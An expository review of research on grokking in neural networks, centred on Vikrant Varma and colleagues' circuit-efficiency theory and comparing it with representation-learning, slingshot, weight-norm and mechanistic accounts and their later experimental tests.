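# Vikrant Varma's circuit-efficiency account and rival explanations of grokking

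## The discovery of grokking and the first explanations, 2022

Grokking is delayed generalization in neural networks. A network fits its training data perfectly but fails on data it has not seen, then learns to answer the unseen cases correctly after many more passes over the same examples. Practitioners call the earlier state overfitting and usually stop training when they reach it, because performance on new data tends to stay flat or get worse from there. Since 2022 researchers have proposed several mechanisms for the late improvement. Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind published one in 2023, based on how efficiently a network uses its weights. Three others came before it, all within a year of the discovery.

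Researchers at OpenAI discovered grokking by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member training a small network went on vacation and forgot to stop the run. The name comes from the novelist Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" to mean understanding something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of the thing observed.

### Learning arithmetic tables

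In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to fill in tables of binary operations. Each table gives one result c for every pair of inputs a and b. The network trained on some of the entries and had to predict the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4.

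Their best-known run used division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. For example, 5 divided by 2 is 51, because 2 × 51 = 102, which is 5 more than 97. A network with two layers and about 400,000 parameters trained on half of the table's 9,312 entries. Its accuracy on that half was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only near step 1,000,000.

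A network can keep changing after it gets every training example right because training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which perfect accuracy does not bring to zero. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer and predicts the answer with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower this loss. Suppose there are 97 possible answers and the logit of the right one exceeds each of the others by 5. The loss is then about 0.50. Doubling all the logits leaves the prediction unchanged but cuts the loss to about 0.004.

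Larger weights produce larger logits, so a network with perfect training accuracy can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights. The standard measure of the weights' overall size is the parameter norm, or weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay counters this growth by pulling every weight toward zero. Power and colleagues used weight decay in most of their runs, shrinking each weight by a thousandth per step, but switched it off for the million-step division run to show how late generalization can begin. A full explanation of grokking must therefore cover training without an explicit penalty on large weights.

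The delay before generalization grew steeply as the training set shrank. On a table for combining reorderings of five objects (the group S₅), with between 25 and 30 percent of the entries in the training set, removing a further 1 percent of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. The time to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With plenty of data, training and validation accuracy rose nearly together, so the long delay occurred only when the training set was close to the minimum size needed for generalization. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorized the training data but did not generalize within the allotted steps, even with 95 percent of the table to train on.

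Power and colleagues compared several training changes on S₅, and weight decay had the largest effect. With it, a network needed less than half as much data to generalize within 100,000 steps as it did with most of the other changes. Decay toward the initial weights instead of toward zero also helped, but less. Power and colleagues inferred that a preference for weights near zero explains part of the benefit but not all of it. They offered no mechanism for the delay, but they did plot the output weights of trained networks, and the numbers formed a circle in the plot for modular addition.

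### Slow representations and unstable optimizers

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), a group of physicists at MIT, started from that geometry. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, they argued that a network generalizes when its internal representation of the inputs takes on the structure of the task, and that grokking occurs when this happens slowly.

They worked mainly with a toy model of ordinary addition. Each number has an embedding, a list of adjustable values that represents it in the network. The model adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small network that produces the answer. Suppose 6 + 8 is in the training set and 5 + 9 is not. If E(5) + E(9) = E(6) + E(8), the decoder receives the same input for both questions, so a model that has learned to answer 14 for 6 + 8 must also answer 14 for 5 + 9. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram, and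 each such parallelogram lets the model answer an unseen question correctly if it has learned the answer to the matching one.

Training creates parallelograms when two training examples share an answer. A decoder that gives different outputs for different inputs can fit both examples only if their embedding sums are equal, so each such pair gives a linear equation. If 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 are both in the training set, and so are 1 + 5 and 2 + 4, adding their equations gives E(0) + E(5) = E(2) + E(3), which neither pair gives on its own. With enough equations, the embeddings must be evenly spaced along a line, though the line can still be shifted or stretched. For the numbers 0 to 5, eight well-chosen examples out of 21 are enough.

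This gave Liu and colleagues a prediction to test. For the numbers 0 to 9, they counted equations and put the threshold at about 40 percent of the data. Below that, a random training set usually leaves the arrangement undetermined. Trained networks showed a transition at the same fraction. To calculate how quickly the arrangement forms, Liu and colleagues replaced the real loss with a simpler one that measures only how far the embeddings are from satisfying the equations. Under this loss, the embeddings approach the line exponentially, and the slowest part of the approach, whose rate they called the grokking rate, sets the time needed. The grokking rate is usually zero below the threshold and rises with more data above it, consistent with the shorter delays that Power and colleagues had seen on larger training sets. The predicted timing matched real networks only qualitatively, as expected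 from a calculation that leaves out the decoder.

The delay comes from the decoder. A fast, flexible decoder can fit the training examples while the embeddings are still disordered, which removes most of the pressure on them to become ordered. Liu and colleagues varied the decoder's learning rate (the size of its training steps) and its weight decay, and found four phases of learning. In "comprehension", the network passes 90 percent accuracy on both training and test data within 100,000 steps, with less than 1,000 steps between the two. In "grokking", it also passes both marks, but the gap is longer. In "memorization", only training accuracy reaches 90 percent, and in "confusion", neither does. Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization on their maps of these phases, which suggested to them that it is a symptom of badly tuned settings. On a transformer learning addition modulo 53,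 strong dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut the time to generalize to under 1,000 steps and removed the delay.

The threshold result is the strongest part of this work, since Liu and colleagues derived it algebraically and it held in training. However, it relies on a model with the addition step built in. For a transformer, the evidence is a plot in which the embeddings form a circle at about the time test accuracy rises. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that such a projection cannot establish that generalization happens only when the structure is present. When they tried a small permutation group, the networks scored better than the parallelograms in their embeddings predicted, so some of the generalization had another source.

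Slow representation learning also leaves open what was still changing the weights in the million-step division run, when the training loss was almost zero and there was no weight decay. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) looked for the answer in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. (A gradient gives how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes.) They repeated the division experiment without weight decay and tracked the norm of the network's last layer, which produces the logits.

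That norm moved in cycles. Once the network had fitted the training data, the last layer's weights grew rapidly while the features feeding into it barely changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network briefly got some training examples wrong, the features shifted abruptly and the norm levelled off. After a while, the norm started growing again. Thilak and colleagues called each cycle a slingshot because they hypothesized that the growing weights reach a sharply curved region of the loss and are flung out of it. Test accuracy typically jumped when the norm stopped growing and levelled off. They reported that without explicit regularization, such as weight decay, grokking happened "almost exclusively" at the onset of slingshots. On this account, grokking is delayed until an instability is strong enough to change the features.

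Thilak and colleagues tested the link between slingshots and grokking by altering the optimizer, Adam. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the recent gradient size plus a small constant, ε. This magnifies very small gradients, and a larger ε limits the effect. As they raised ε, the slingshots became fewer and then vanished, and the networks stopped grokking. At the largest setting tested on the division task, 10⁻⁵, the network had not generalized after 500,000 updates. Stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which accumulates recent gradients but does not rescale them this way, produced neither slingshots nor generalization in 1.5 million steps. These tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because a larger ε also shrinks every late update, so the networks that failed to grok had less chance to change, with or without a spike.

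Slingshots are not the only way to generalize. As Thilak and colleagues increased weight decay, the slingshots and the delay disappeared, and test accuracy climbed early. Rescaling the last layer's weights and inputs to a fixed length could also bring good test accuracy without the instability. They suggested that keeping the weight norm from growing uncontrollably may matter most, with slingshots as one accidental way of doing it, and said they had no satisfactory theory of the cycles. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) still treated the cause as unknown. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) tied the spikes to low numerical precision, and *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) traced them to a numerical failure in computing the softmax. In the latter paper's experiments, when weight decay was already controlling the norm, the spikes only slowed grokking.

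### Weight norm as the hidden variable

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), three members of the MIT group, based an explanation of grokking on the weight norm. They trained networks at a range of fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm w constant, and recorded the training and test loss. Plotted against w, the training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, falls as w grows, and then stays near zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum around a particular norm, wc. Above wc, the training loss stays near zero while the test loss rises.

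The delay follows from this mismatch. A network that starts with a norm w0 well above wc quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. There the training gradient is almost zero, and weight decay is the only force still acting. Decay of strength γ removes a constant fraction of the norm per unit of time, so

w(t) ≈ w0 · exp(−γt).

The network generalizes when w(t) has come down to wc. Setting the two equal and solving for t gives

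t ≈ ln(w0/wc) / γ.

Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the delay, while doubling the initial norm adds only a fixed amount, ln 2/γ. The derivation holds only if w0 is larger than wc, the training loss stays negligible while the weights shrink, and only weight decay shrinks them. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) later derived a delay of the same form in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. Across 293 training runs, they found that the delay depended in this way on both weight decay and the logarithm of the norm ratio.

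Liu and colleagues first tried the idea on a teacher-student task, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another with random weights (the teacher). The two had the same architecture, and the student saw 100 examples. Test loss was lowest when the student's norm was about that of a standard initialization. Students that started at half that norm generalized quickly at any level of weight decay. Students that started at twice that norm never generalized without weight decay, generalized after a long delay with a decay of 0.03, and generalized quickly with a decay of 1. In a finer sweep between 0.03 and 1, the time to fit the training data stayed the same, while the time to reach 95 percent test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay, as the formula predicts.

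If a large initial weight norm causes grokking, enlarging the initial weights should produce it on ordinary data. Networks trained on MNIST, a standard dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, normally don't grok. Liu and colleagues cut the training set to 1,000 images and multiplied the initial weights by a constant greater than one. The network then fitted the training images quickly and improved on the test images much later. The inverse relation between delay and weight decay held for decay between about 0.1 and 1, but with weaker decay the network generalized sooner than predicted. Using little data and enlarged initial weights also delayed generalization on film reviews and on a molecular property, though the effect on the reviews was weak.

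Power and colleagues had seen grokking without artificially enlarged weights, which *Omnigrok* explains by how networks learn representations. A decoder for addition has to learn on the order of p² separate cases when the embeddings are disordered, where p is the number of symbols, but only about p when they are well ordered. The suitable weight norm is therefore larger for a bad representation than for a good one, and a network that memorizes first ends up with a norm too large for the generalizing solution. Consistent with this, the norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 rose during overfitting, peaked, and fell below its starting value as the network generalized. When Liu and colleagues started the same transformer with somewhat smaller weights and held the norm fixed throughout, training and test accuracy rose together and the delay almost vanished. MNIST does not depend on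 representation learning in this way because raw pixels already support decent test accuracy.

*Omnigrok* explains the delay as the time the weights take to shrink. Interventions support this claim for networks with weight decay, but it is much looser for networks without it. At γ = 0, meaning no weight decay, the formula predicts an infinite delay. The large-norm students in the teacher-student test matched that prediction, but the original division network and the network in the molecule experiment both generalized without weight decay. Liu and colleagues assumed that some implicit regularization, a shrinking effect built into the training process, was responsible in such cases, but they did not identify it. They also described the U-shaped test loss as empirically common but not provably universal. They explained why the generalizing solution should need smaller weights than the memorizing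 one only for toy addition, by counting cases. The efficiency-based account of 2023 took up that question.

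## The modular-addition mechanism and the circuit-efficiency theory, 2023

Power and colleagues and the MIT group had both seen the numbers form a circle in plots of networks trained on modular addition, but neither had shown how the network used that circle. Nanda and Lieberum (2022) worked this out from the weights of a network that had grokked, in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) expanded the work in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, a spotlight paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

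### Addition as rotation

The network was a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay to do addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It fitted those pairs quickly and generalized after about 10,000 epochs (passes over the training set).

The network's method resembles adding hours on a clock. Each number a corresponds to a rotation by the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets the frequency. Rotating by ωa and then by ωb gives a rotation by ω(a+b). Because 113 steps make exactly k full turns, a sum above 112 gives the same rotation as its remainder after division by 113.

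The embedding supplies the sine and cosine of ωa and ωb. The network's middle layers multiply these together and combine them according to two trigonometric identities:

cos(ω(a+b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a+b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

The output weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(ω(a+b−c)) = cos(ω(a+b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a+b))sin(ωc)

For a given c, cos(ωc) and sin(ωc) are fixed numbers, so this step needs only a weighted sum. The logit for c is the sum of cos(ω(a+b−c)) over a few frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

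One frequency would separate the answers poorly. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbor 0.998. The trained network used five "key frequencies", with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbor about −2, because the waves all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 percent. Other networks that generalized under weight decay, including some with two layers or a different modulus, used variants of the same method with different frequencies.

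### Three phases of training

Once they knew the five key frequencies, Nanda and colleagues defined two measures of how far the rotation method had developed at each point in training. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training data after removing those frequencies from the logits. Removing them has little effect on a network that has memorized its answers, because memorization spreads over all frequencies, but it sharply raises the loss of a network that relies on rotations. The *restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept.

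Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorization (epochs 0 to 1,400).** Training loss and excluded loss fell together, so the network was fitting its examples without rotations.
- **Circuit formation (epochs 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose, the restricted loss began to fall and the weights shrank. The network was gradually replacing memorized answers with computed ones.
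- **Cleanup (epochs 9,400 to 14,000).** The weights shrank faster as weight decay removed what remained of the memorization, and test loss suddenly dropped.

The jump in test performance therefore came after the generalizing circuit had formed. This is strong evidence against the idea that a network moves randomly among solutions until it reaches one that generalizes. Many of the one-layer networks also grokked without slingshots, so Nanda and colleagues concluded that slingshots are unnecessary when weight decay or another form of regularization is present.

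### Precursors of the efficiency explanation

The rotation method explains how a grokked network adds, but not why training replaces a memorized solution that already fits the data. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues credited Rohin Shah with an early answer. He suggested in 2021 that generalizing solutions reach a lower loss than memorizing ones.

Nanda and colleagues developed a similar answer in Appendix E, which they labelled as speculation. A memorizing solution becomes more complex with every training example while a generalizing solution does not, so above some amount of data the generalizing solution is simpler. They argued that, at equal training loss, the generalizing solution then has smaller weights, so weight decay moves the network toward it. The network memorizes first because the generalizing solution is harder to reach.

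Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, built an abstract model from the same ingredients. They treated a network as a set of patterns, each of which classifies a growing share of the training examples, following its own S-shaped curve. Grokking occurs when a fast pattern generalizes poorly and a slow one generalizes well and is "preferred", meaning that it determines test performance on any example that both patterns fit. The same model can produce double descent, in which test performance improves, worsens and improves again as training continues or the network gets larger. Davies and colleagues inferred that grokking should also appear as network size increases, and they found this on division modulo 97. However, they built the preference into the model as an assumption, and they only speculated that weight decay might hinder memorization.

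### The three ingredients

Varma and Shah, who contributed equally, and their colleagues replaced this unspecified preference with a measurable quantity in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). They used "circuit" for any mechanism inside a network that turns inputs into logits. They called one circuit more efficient than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm.

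Varma and colleagues explained grokking with three conditions: a generalizing circuit and a memorizing circuit both fit the training data, the generalizing circuit is more efficient, and the network learns it more slowly. Without the third condition, the network would generalize from the start. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues had already found the generalizing circuit and shown that it develops late. Varma and colleagues added the claim about efficiency. They argued that a memorizing circuit has to store more as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit does not, so the generalizing circuit is more efficient above a critical dataset size.

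Efficiency matters because training minimizes a sum of two terms:

total loss = cross-entropy + (α/2) · (parameter norm)²

The constant α sets the strength of weight decay. When a circuit already fits the training data, larger logits keep lowering its cross-entropy, but they need larger weights, which raise the weight penalty. At a minimum of the total loss, these two effects balance for each circuit. An efficient circuit produces larger logits for the same penalty, so its effects balance at a larger logit size. A network that has memorized its data can therefore lower its total loss by strengthening the generalizing circuit and weakening the memorizing one, even though its training accuracy is already perfect.

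### How the weight divides between circuits

Varma and colleagues made this precise for idealized circuits in Theorem D.4. The theorem assumes that the network's output is a weighted sum of circuits that all produce the same logits on the training data. Each circuit has a weight w and a parameter norm P, measured at w = 1. A smaller P means a more efficient circuit.

The theorem also needs a rule for how the norm grows with w. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the output by c^κ. Varma and colleagues therefore assumed that a circuit with weight w has the norm w^(1/κ) · P, and they let κ be any positive number. Its contribution to the penalty is then

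(α/2) · w^(2/κ) · P²

Since the circuits agree on the training data, the cross-entropy depends only on their total weight. What remains is to divide that total so that the penalty is as small as possible. The solution depends on κ:

- If κ is less than 2, every circuit gets some weight, in proportion to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).
- If κ is 2 or more, the most efficient circuit gets all the weight.

In their main simulation, Varma and colleagues set κ to 1.2, the generalizing circuit's norm to 1 and the memorizing circuit's norm to 2. The exponent is then −2.4/0.8 = −3, so the generalizing circuit gets eight times the weight of the memorizing one.

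With κ = 1.2, each circuit's penalty is proportional to w^(5/3) · P². Putting a weight of 8 on the generalizing circuit and 1 on the memorizing circuit gives a total penalty of 32 + 4 = 36. Putting all 9 on the generalizing circuit gives about 38.9, and putting it all on the memorizing circuit gives about 156. The inefficient circuit keeps a small share because the penalty grows faster than the weight, so the first bit of weight on any circuit adds little penalty. When κ is 2 or more, the penalty grows no faster than the weight, so spreading the weight doesn't lower the total penalty.

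In Varma and colleagues' model, the decay strength α multiplies both circuits' penalties equally and cancels from the ratio. Stronger decay affects the total weight and could make the switch happen sooner, but it does not change which circuit ends up larger. Nanda and colleagues' networks had failed to generalize on addition modulo 53 at the usual weight decay but succeeded at five times that strength. They had guessed, contrary to this model, that memorizing such a small table takes so little weight that only stronger decay favors the generalizing solution.

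### Three simulations

The theorem gives the best final weights, but grokking also depends on the order in which a network learns its circuits. Varma and colleagues therefore simulated training with two circuits, each a fixed lookup table with 113 possible answers. The generalizing table gave the right answer on both training and test inputs, while the memorizing table was right on training inputs but confidently wrong on test inputs. Gradient descent adjusted only the weights on the two tables.

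To control how fast each circuit learned, Varma and his colleagues made each weight the product of two learned factors. The gradient on one factor is proportional to the other, so a product with a tiny factor grows slowly at first. For both circuits, one factor started at 0. The other started at 1 for the memorizing circuit and at 0.005 for the generalizing circuit.

The simulation produced grokking when all three ingredients were present. The memorizing circuit grew first, and the generalizing circuit became substantial only around step 2,500. It then took over most of the weight, while the test loss and the total parameter norm fell.

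In the second simulation, Varma and colleagues raised the generalizing circuit's norm from 1 to 4, which made it less efficient than the memorizing circuit. The generalizing circuit never grew, and the test loss stayed high. Even at the theoretical optimum, it would have had only a ninth of the total weight, too little to override the memorizing circuit's wrong answers.

In the third simulation, they restored the original norms and started both circuits' second factors at 1, so that neither had a head start. The generalizing circuit was at least as strong as the memorizing one throughout. Test loss closely followed training loss, with no delay.

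These runs show that the three ingredients are sufficient for grokking in a system designed to contain them, but not that real networks contain them. Nor is the eightfold ratio a prediction about any real network. Shah wrote in the LessWrong comments on *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the team had at first expected norms and logits in real networks to follow the power law set by κ, but almost all their evidence seemed to contradict it. He added that they might have measured the wrong thing, since their data on memorization came from networks trained on random labels. The more general claim, that weight decay shifts a network toward its more efficient circuit, does not require this power law.

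### How the two accounts fit together

Nanda and colleagues identified the generalizing circuit for one task and tracked its growth. Varma and colleagues proposed a reason why such a circuit displaces memorization, on this task and others. Shah said the Varma paper elaborated, formalized and confirmed the theory that Nanda and colleagues had proposed. Shah also acknowledged that the circuit's smooth growth contradicted one part of the 2021 explanation, that the network reaches the generalizing solution by a random walk. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research, still presented the Nanda and Varma accounts as complementary in November 2026.

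Varma and colleagues also used the rotation method to split a network's logits into a generalizing part, which the method would produce, and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. In one randomly chosen run, training accuracy was perfect by step 200, when the parameter norm was at its peak. By step 1,500 the norm had fallen and the generalizing part of the correct logit exceeded the memorizing part. Test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and the network generalized well by step 6,000. This sequence matches the theory, although the split tends to overestimate the generalizing circuit and underestimate the memorizing one.

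In 2024 Daniel Filan interviewed Varma about the theory on the podcast AXRP and asked what the two circuits correspond to in a real network. In the theory, each circuit has its own parameters, and the two interact only when their logits are added. Varma called this "completely unrealistic" but said that the simplified model still made good predictions. In real networks, the memorizing and generalizing circuits share many weights, far more than they would by chance. A circuit may also change form as it grows or shrinks, rather than just being scaled by a single multiplier.

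Filan also asked why test accuracy jumps during cleanup if the generalizing circuit forms earlier. Varma answered that a prediction depends only on which logit is highest. As long as the memorizing circuit produces larger logits, the network gives that circuit's wrong answers on unseen inputs, so accuracy doesn't change as the generalizing circuit grows. In the simplified model, accuracy would jump from 0 to 100 percent as soon as the generalizing circuit became stronger than the memorizing one. Real networks pass through intermediate accuracies because the generalizing circuit is more confident on some inputs than on others. To get every input right, the network has to lose most of its memorizing circuit. Varma added that the theory mainly describes the outcome of training, and much less how the circuits interact along the way.

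### Why the generalizing circuit is slow to form

The theory assumes that networks learn the generalizing circuit slowly. Varma told Filan that the reason was "very much left unexplained" in the paper, and suggested that it lies in how many parts each circuit needs. A network can memorize examples one at a time, and each one lowers the loss by itself. A generalizing circuit needs several parts that work only in combination. While all of them are weak, improving any one barely changes the loss, so the gradients are small. As the parts strengthen, they increase one another's gradients and growth accelerates. The simulation imitates this by multiplying two factors.

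Nanda and Lieberum had given much the same account, and they considered how such a circuit could start to form. Each part might be useful by itself before the others exist, as a light-sensitive membrane is useful before an eye has a lens, but they found that this could not be the whole explanation. A network trained to continue repeated stretches of random symbols learned both components that the solution required, even though neither lowered the loss alone.

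They thought it more likely that a randomly initialized network already contains faint versions of many circuits, and that training amplifies the useful ones. Varma also found this idea the most plausible. Modular addition provides some support for it, since the key frequencies are typically those that were strongest at initialization. But the idea does not predict how long a network will take to grok. Varma and colleagues left open why generalizing circuits develop slowly and why the delay increases steeply as the training set shrinks.

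## Predictions about training-set size and their tests, 2023 to 2026

Circuit efficiency explains grokking only if the generalizing circuit is the more efficient one. Varma and colleagues argued that whether it is depends on training-set size, and they drew four predictions from this argument.

### The critical dataset size

Suppose a network trained with weight decay has found the most efficient way to fit its training examples. If one example is added, any solution that fits the larger set also fits the original set, so it cannot be more efficient than the solution already found. Efficiency can therefore only stay the same or fall as the training set grows.

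A generalizing circuit already gives the correct answer for any example added to the training set, so its efficiency stays constant as the set grows. A memorizing circuit has to store nearly every new answer, which takes extra parameter norm for the same logits, so its efficiency falls.

Varma and colleagues supposed that with fewer than about five examples, memorizing is more efficient than building a generalizing circuit. If the task has enough possible inputs, the two efficiencies must then cross at some number of examples, called the critical dataset size. Weight decay favors memorization well below this size and the generalizing circuit well above it, where the network should grok. The strength of weight decay affects both circuits equally, so it should not change the critical size. The theory does not give a value for the critical size, as Varma acknowledged to Filan. It also assumes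 that training finds the most efficient solution, which turned out to be doubtful.

### Measuring efficiency

The main tests used a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The first prediction was that memorization becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while generalization does not.

Varma and colleagues measured memorization alone by training networks on random labels, which leave nothing to generalize. For generalization alone, they trained networks on large parts of the table and kept those in which the rotation method produced more than 95 percent of the logit norm. Among networks with similar logits for the correct answer, the random-label networks needed a larger parameter norm as the number of examples grew, but the generalizing networks did not.

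This is the most direct evidence for the theory's premise. However, the generalizing networks all came from large training sets, so the claim that their efficiency stays constant near the crossing point is an extrapolation. Random labels may also be harder to memorize than real sums, because a network that memorizes addition can store one answer for both a + b and b + a. Efficiency varied widely between random seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones, so each run may have its own critical size.

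### Ungrokking

If a grokked network continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, the memorizing circuit becomes more efficient than the generalizing one. Weight decay should then shift the network back to memorization, and test accuracy should collapse. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. They predicted that accuracy would drop sharply around a particular subset size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

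Varma and colleagues confirmed both predictions by training networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continuing on smaller subsets. Training accuracy stayed perfect, but final test accuracy fell from near 100 percent to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. The curves of test accuracy against subset size almost coincided for different strengths of weight decay. On nine further tasks from modular arithmetic and permutation groups, another 100,000 training steps on a reduced set also lowered test accuracy in many cases, often to almost zero. For most of these tasks, changing the weight decay did not change the subset size at which accuracy fell.

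Neural networks often lose an old skill when they train on new data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Reviewers asked how ungrokking differs. Varma told Filan that an ungrokking network trains on no new data, only less of the old, and that its accuracy drops at a threshold instead of declining smoothly. Filan suggested that weaker weight decay should slow ungrokking without changing where it ends. Varma was fairly sure that the team had seen this, but they had not published it.

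### Semi-grokking

The fourth prediction was more tentative. When two circuits are equally efficient, the theory allows one to take all the weight or both to share it, depending on how logits grow with norm. Sharing would produce semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy.

Semi-grokking is hard to find because generalization is extremely slow on small training sets and the critical size varies with the seed. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the typical critical size. They hoped the two circuits would happen to match in a few runs. At least 6 of the 200 networks clearly semi-grokked, and the example they highlighted reached 83 percent test accuracy.

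Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. One trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55 percent accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100 percent. Varma and colleagues suspected that training had found a more efficient generalizing circuit. They guessed that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more time. If so, those networks had not reached a lasting balance between two circuits, and support for the semi-grokking prediction is weak.

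### Dependence on the starting point

The experiments gave two estimates of the critical size. Freshly initialized networks reached a test accuracy of about 0.7 with around 2,000 examples, while ungrokking networks ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. The two estimates should agree if the critical size depended only on the task and the architecture. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

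The ungrokking estimate is probably closer to the critical size in the theory. In every small-data comparison, networks started from grokked weights ended with a lower training loss than networks started from random ones. The fresh networks had therefore not reached the best available solution, and the theory describes that solution. By this estimate, the critical size is about 6 to 8 percent of the table, and fresh networks need considerably more data to generalize in any practical amount of time.

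### Representation learning and random walks

Varma told Filan that ungrokking counts against two rival explanations. One is that a network generalizes because it has found the right representation, in which case removing examples afterward should not matter. The other is the random walk among solutions that Beren Millidge proposed in 2022. Varma argued that it either has no bearing on ungrokking or predicts the opposite, since the network has already reached a solution that generalizes.

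Liu and colleagues' version of representation learning is harder to dismiss because it has its own data threshold. Below that threshold, the training examples usually give too few equations to determine the embeddings. But if a network learns evenly spaced embeddings and then loses half of its examples, even spacing still satisfies every remaining equation, so the simplified loss stays at zero and nothing pushes the embeddings to change. The theory therefore allows the network to lose its structure but doesn't explain why it would. That requires another force that favors memorization, such as efficiency under weight decay.

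Semi-grokking is weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' representation theory, because an incomplete set of parallelograms would also let a network answer only some unseen questions. Varma and colleagues, however, wrote that the theory does not explain semi-grokking.

A random walk could in principle lead away from the generalizing solution, because more solutions fit a smaller training set. The stronger objection to this explanation is that Varma and colleagues computed every update from the whole training set, so there was no sampling noise to cause a random walk.

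Noise can still matter in other settings. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) studied networks without nonlinearities, trained on small random batches with a penalty on large weights. From random weights, a network reached the best solution in about 10 epochs. When started in a poorer solution, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs, until batch noise pushed it over a barrier in the loss. The logarithm of the escape time rose in proportion to batch size divided by learning rate, as expected for noise-driven escape. Such barriers could explain why fresh and grokked networks reach different solutions on the same data, but batch noise cannot explain how Varma and colleagues' networks eventually escaped.

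Generalization can also collapse when the training set does not shrink. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on part of MNIST without weight decay for about 10 million steps. Its test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and later fell to about 50 percent, while its training accuracy stayed perfect. Weight decay reduced this "anti-grokking". The efficiency theory assumes weight decay, so it does not cover this case, but the result means that a collapse alone does not show that memorization has become more efficient, and the sharp dependence on subset size is more specific evidence of that.

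### Larger and smaller networks

Huang, Hu and colleagues repeated the addition experiments with smaller networks in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024). Varma and colleagues' networks had a width, the length of a network's internal vectors, of 128. Networks of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect validation accuracy, and networks of width 32 needed about 4,000. Huang and colleagues concluded that the critical training-set size falls as networks grow.

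They also reported semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples at every width. Their evidence for the range is accuracy averaged over 11 seeds, and this average would also be intermediate if some networks generalized fully and others not at all. However, they did show individual training curves that plateau at intermediate accuracy.

Very small networks cannot memorize all their examples. With 3,000 examples, a network of width 8 first fitted some of them, and then its training and validation accuracy rose together while its norm increased. It had to generalize to reduce the training loss, whatever the weight penalty. Huang and colleagues predicted double descent on small training sets. The smallest networks should generalize somewhat because they cannot memorize, medium ones should memorize, and large ones should generalize because critical size falls as networks grow. With 2,600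 examples, validation accuracy fell to zero for widths between 24 and 40 and was higher for narrower and wider networks. With 4,000, the dip disappeared. They also predicted that a harder rule would deepen the dip, and found that it did for (a + b)² modulo 113.

These results extend the theory, but Huang and colleagues inferred the balance between circuits from validation accuracy and did not measure efficiency. The generalizing circuit may be more efficient in larger networks, or larger networks may just learn it sooner.

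Song and Ye examined speed directly in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026). They trained transformers of many sizes on half of a modular division table and measured how long each size took to generalize. They also measured how long each took to memorize an equal number of random labels. Small networks generalized faster than they memorized, and they showed no delay even when their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorize the data. Delays began near the size at which the two times were equal, but were systematically offset from it.

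Song and Ye fitted formulas for the two times on primes up to 139. The formulas implied that no network size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. No size they tested at 197 or 199 showed a delay in all ten seeds. This supports the theory's requirement that the generalizing circuit be slower to learn. It also means a network can generalize without a delay for reasons other than a lack of room to memorize.

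### Low data or slow training

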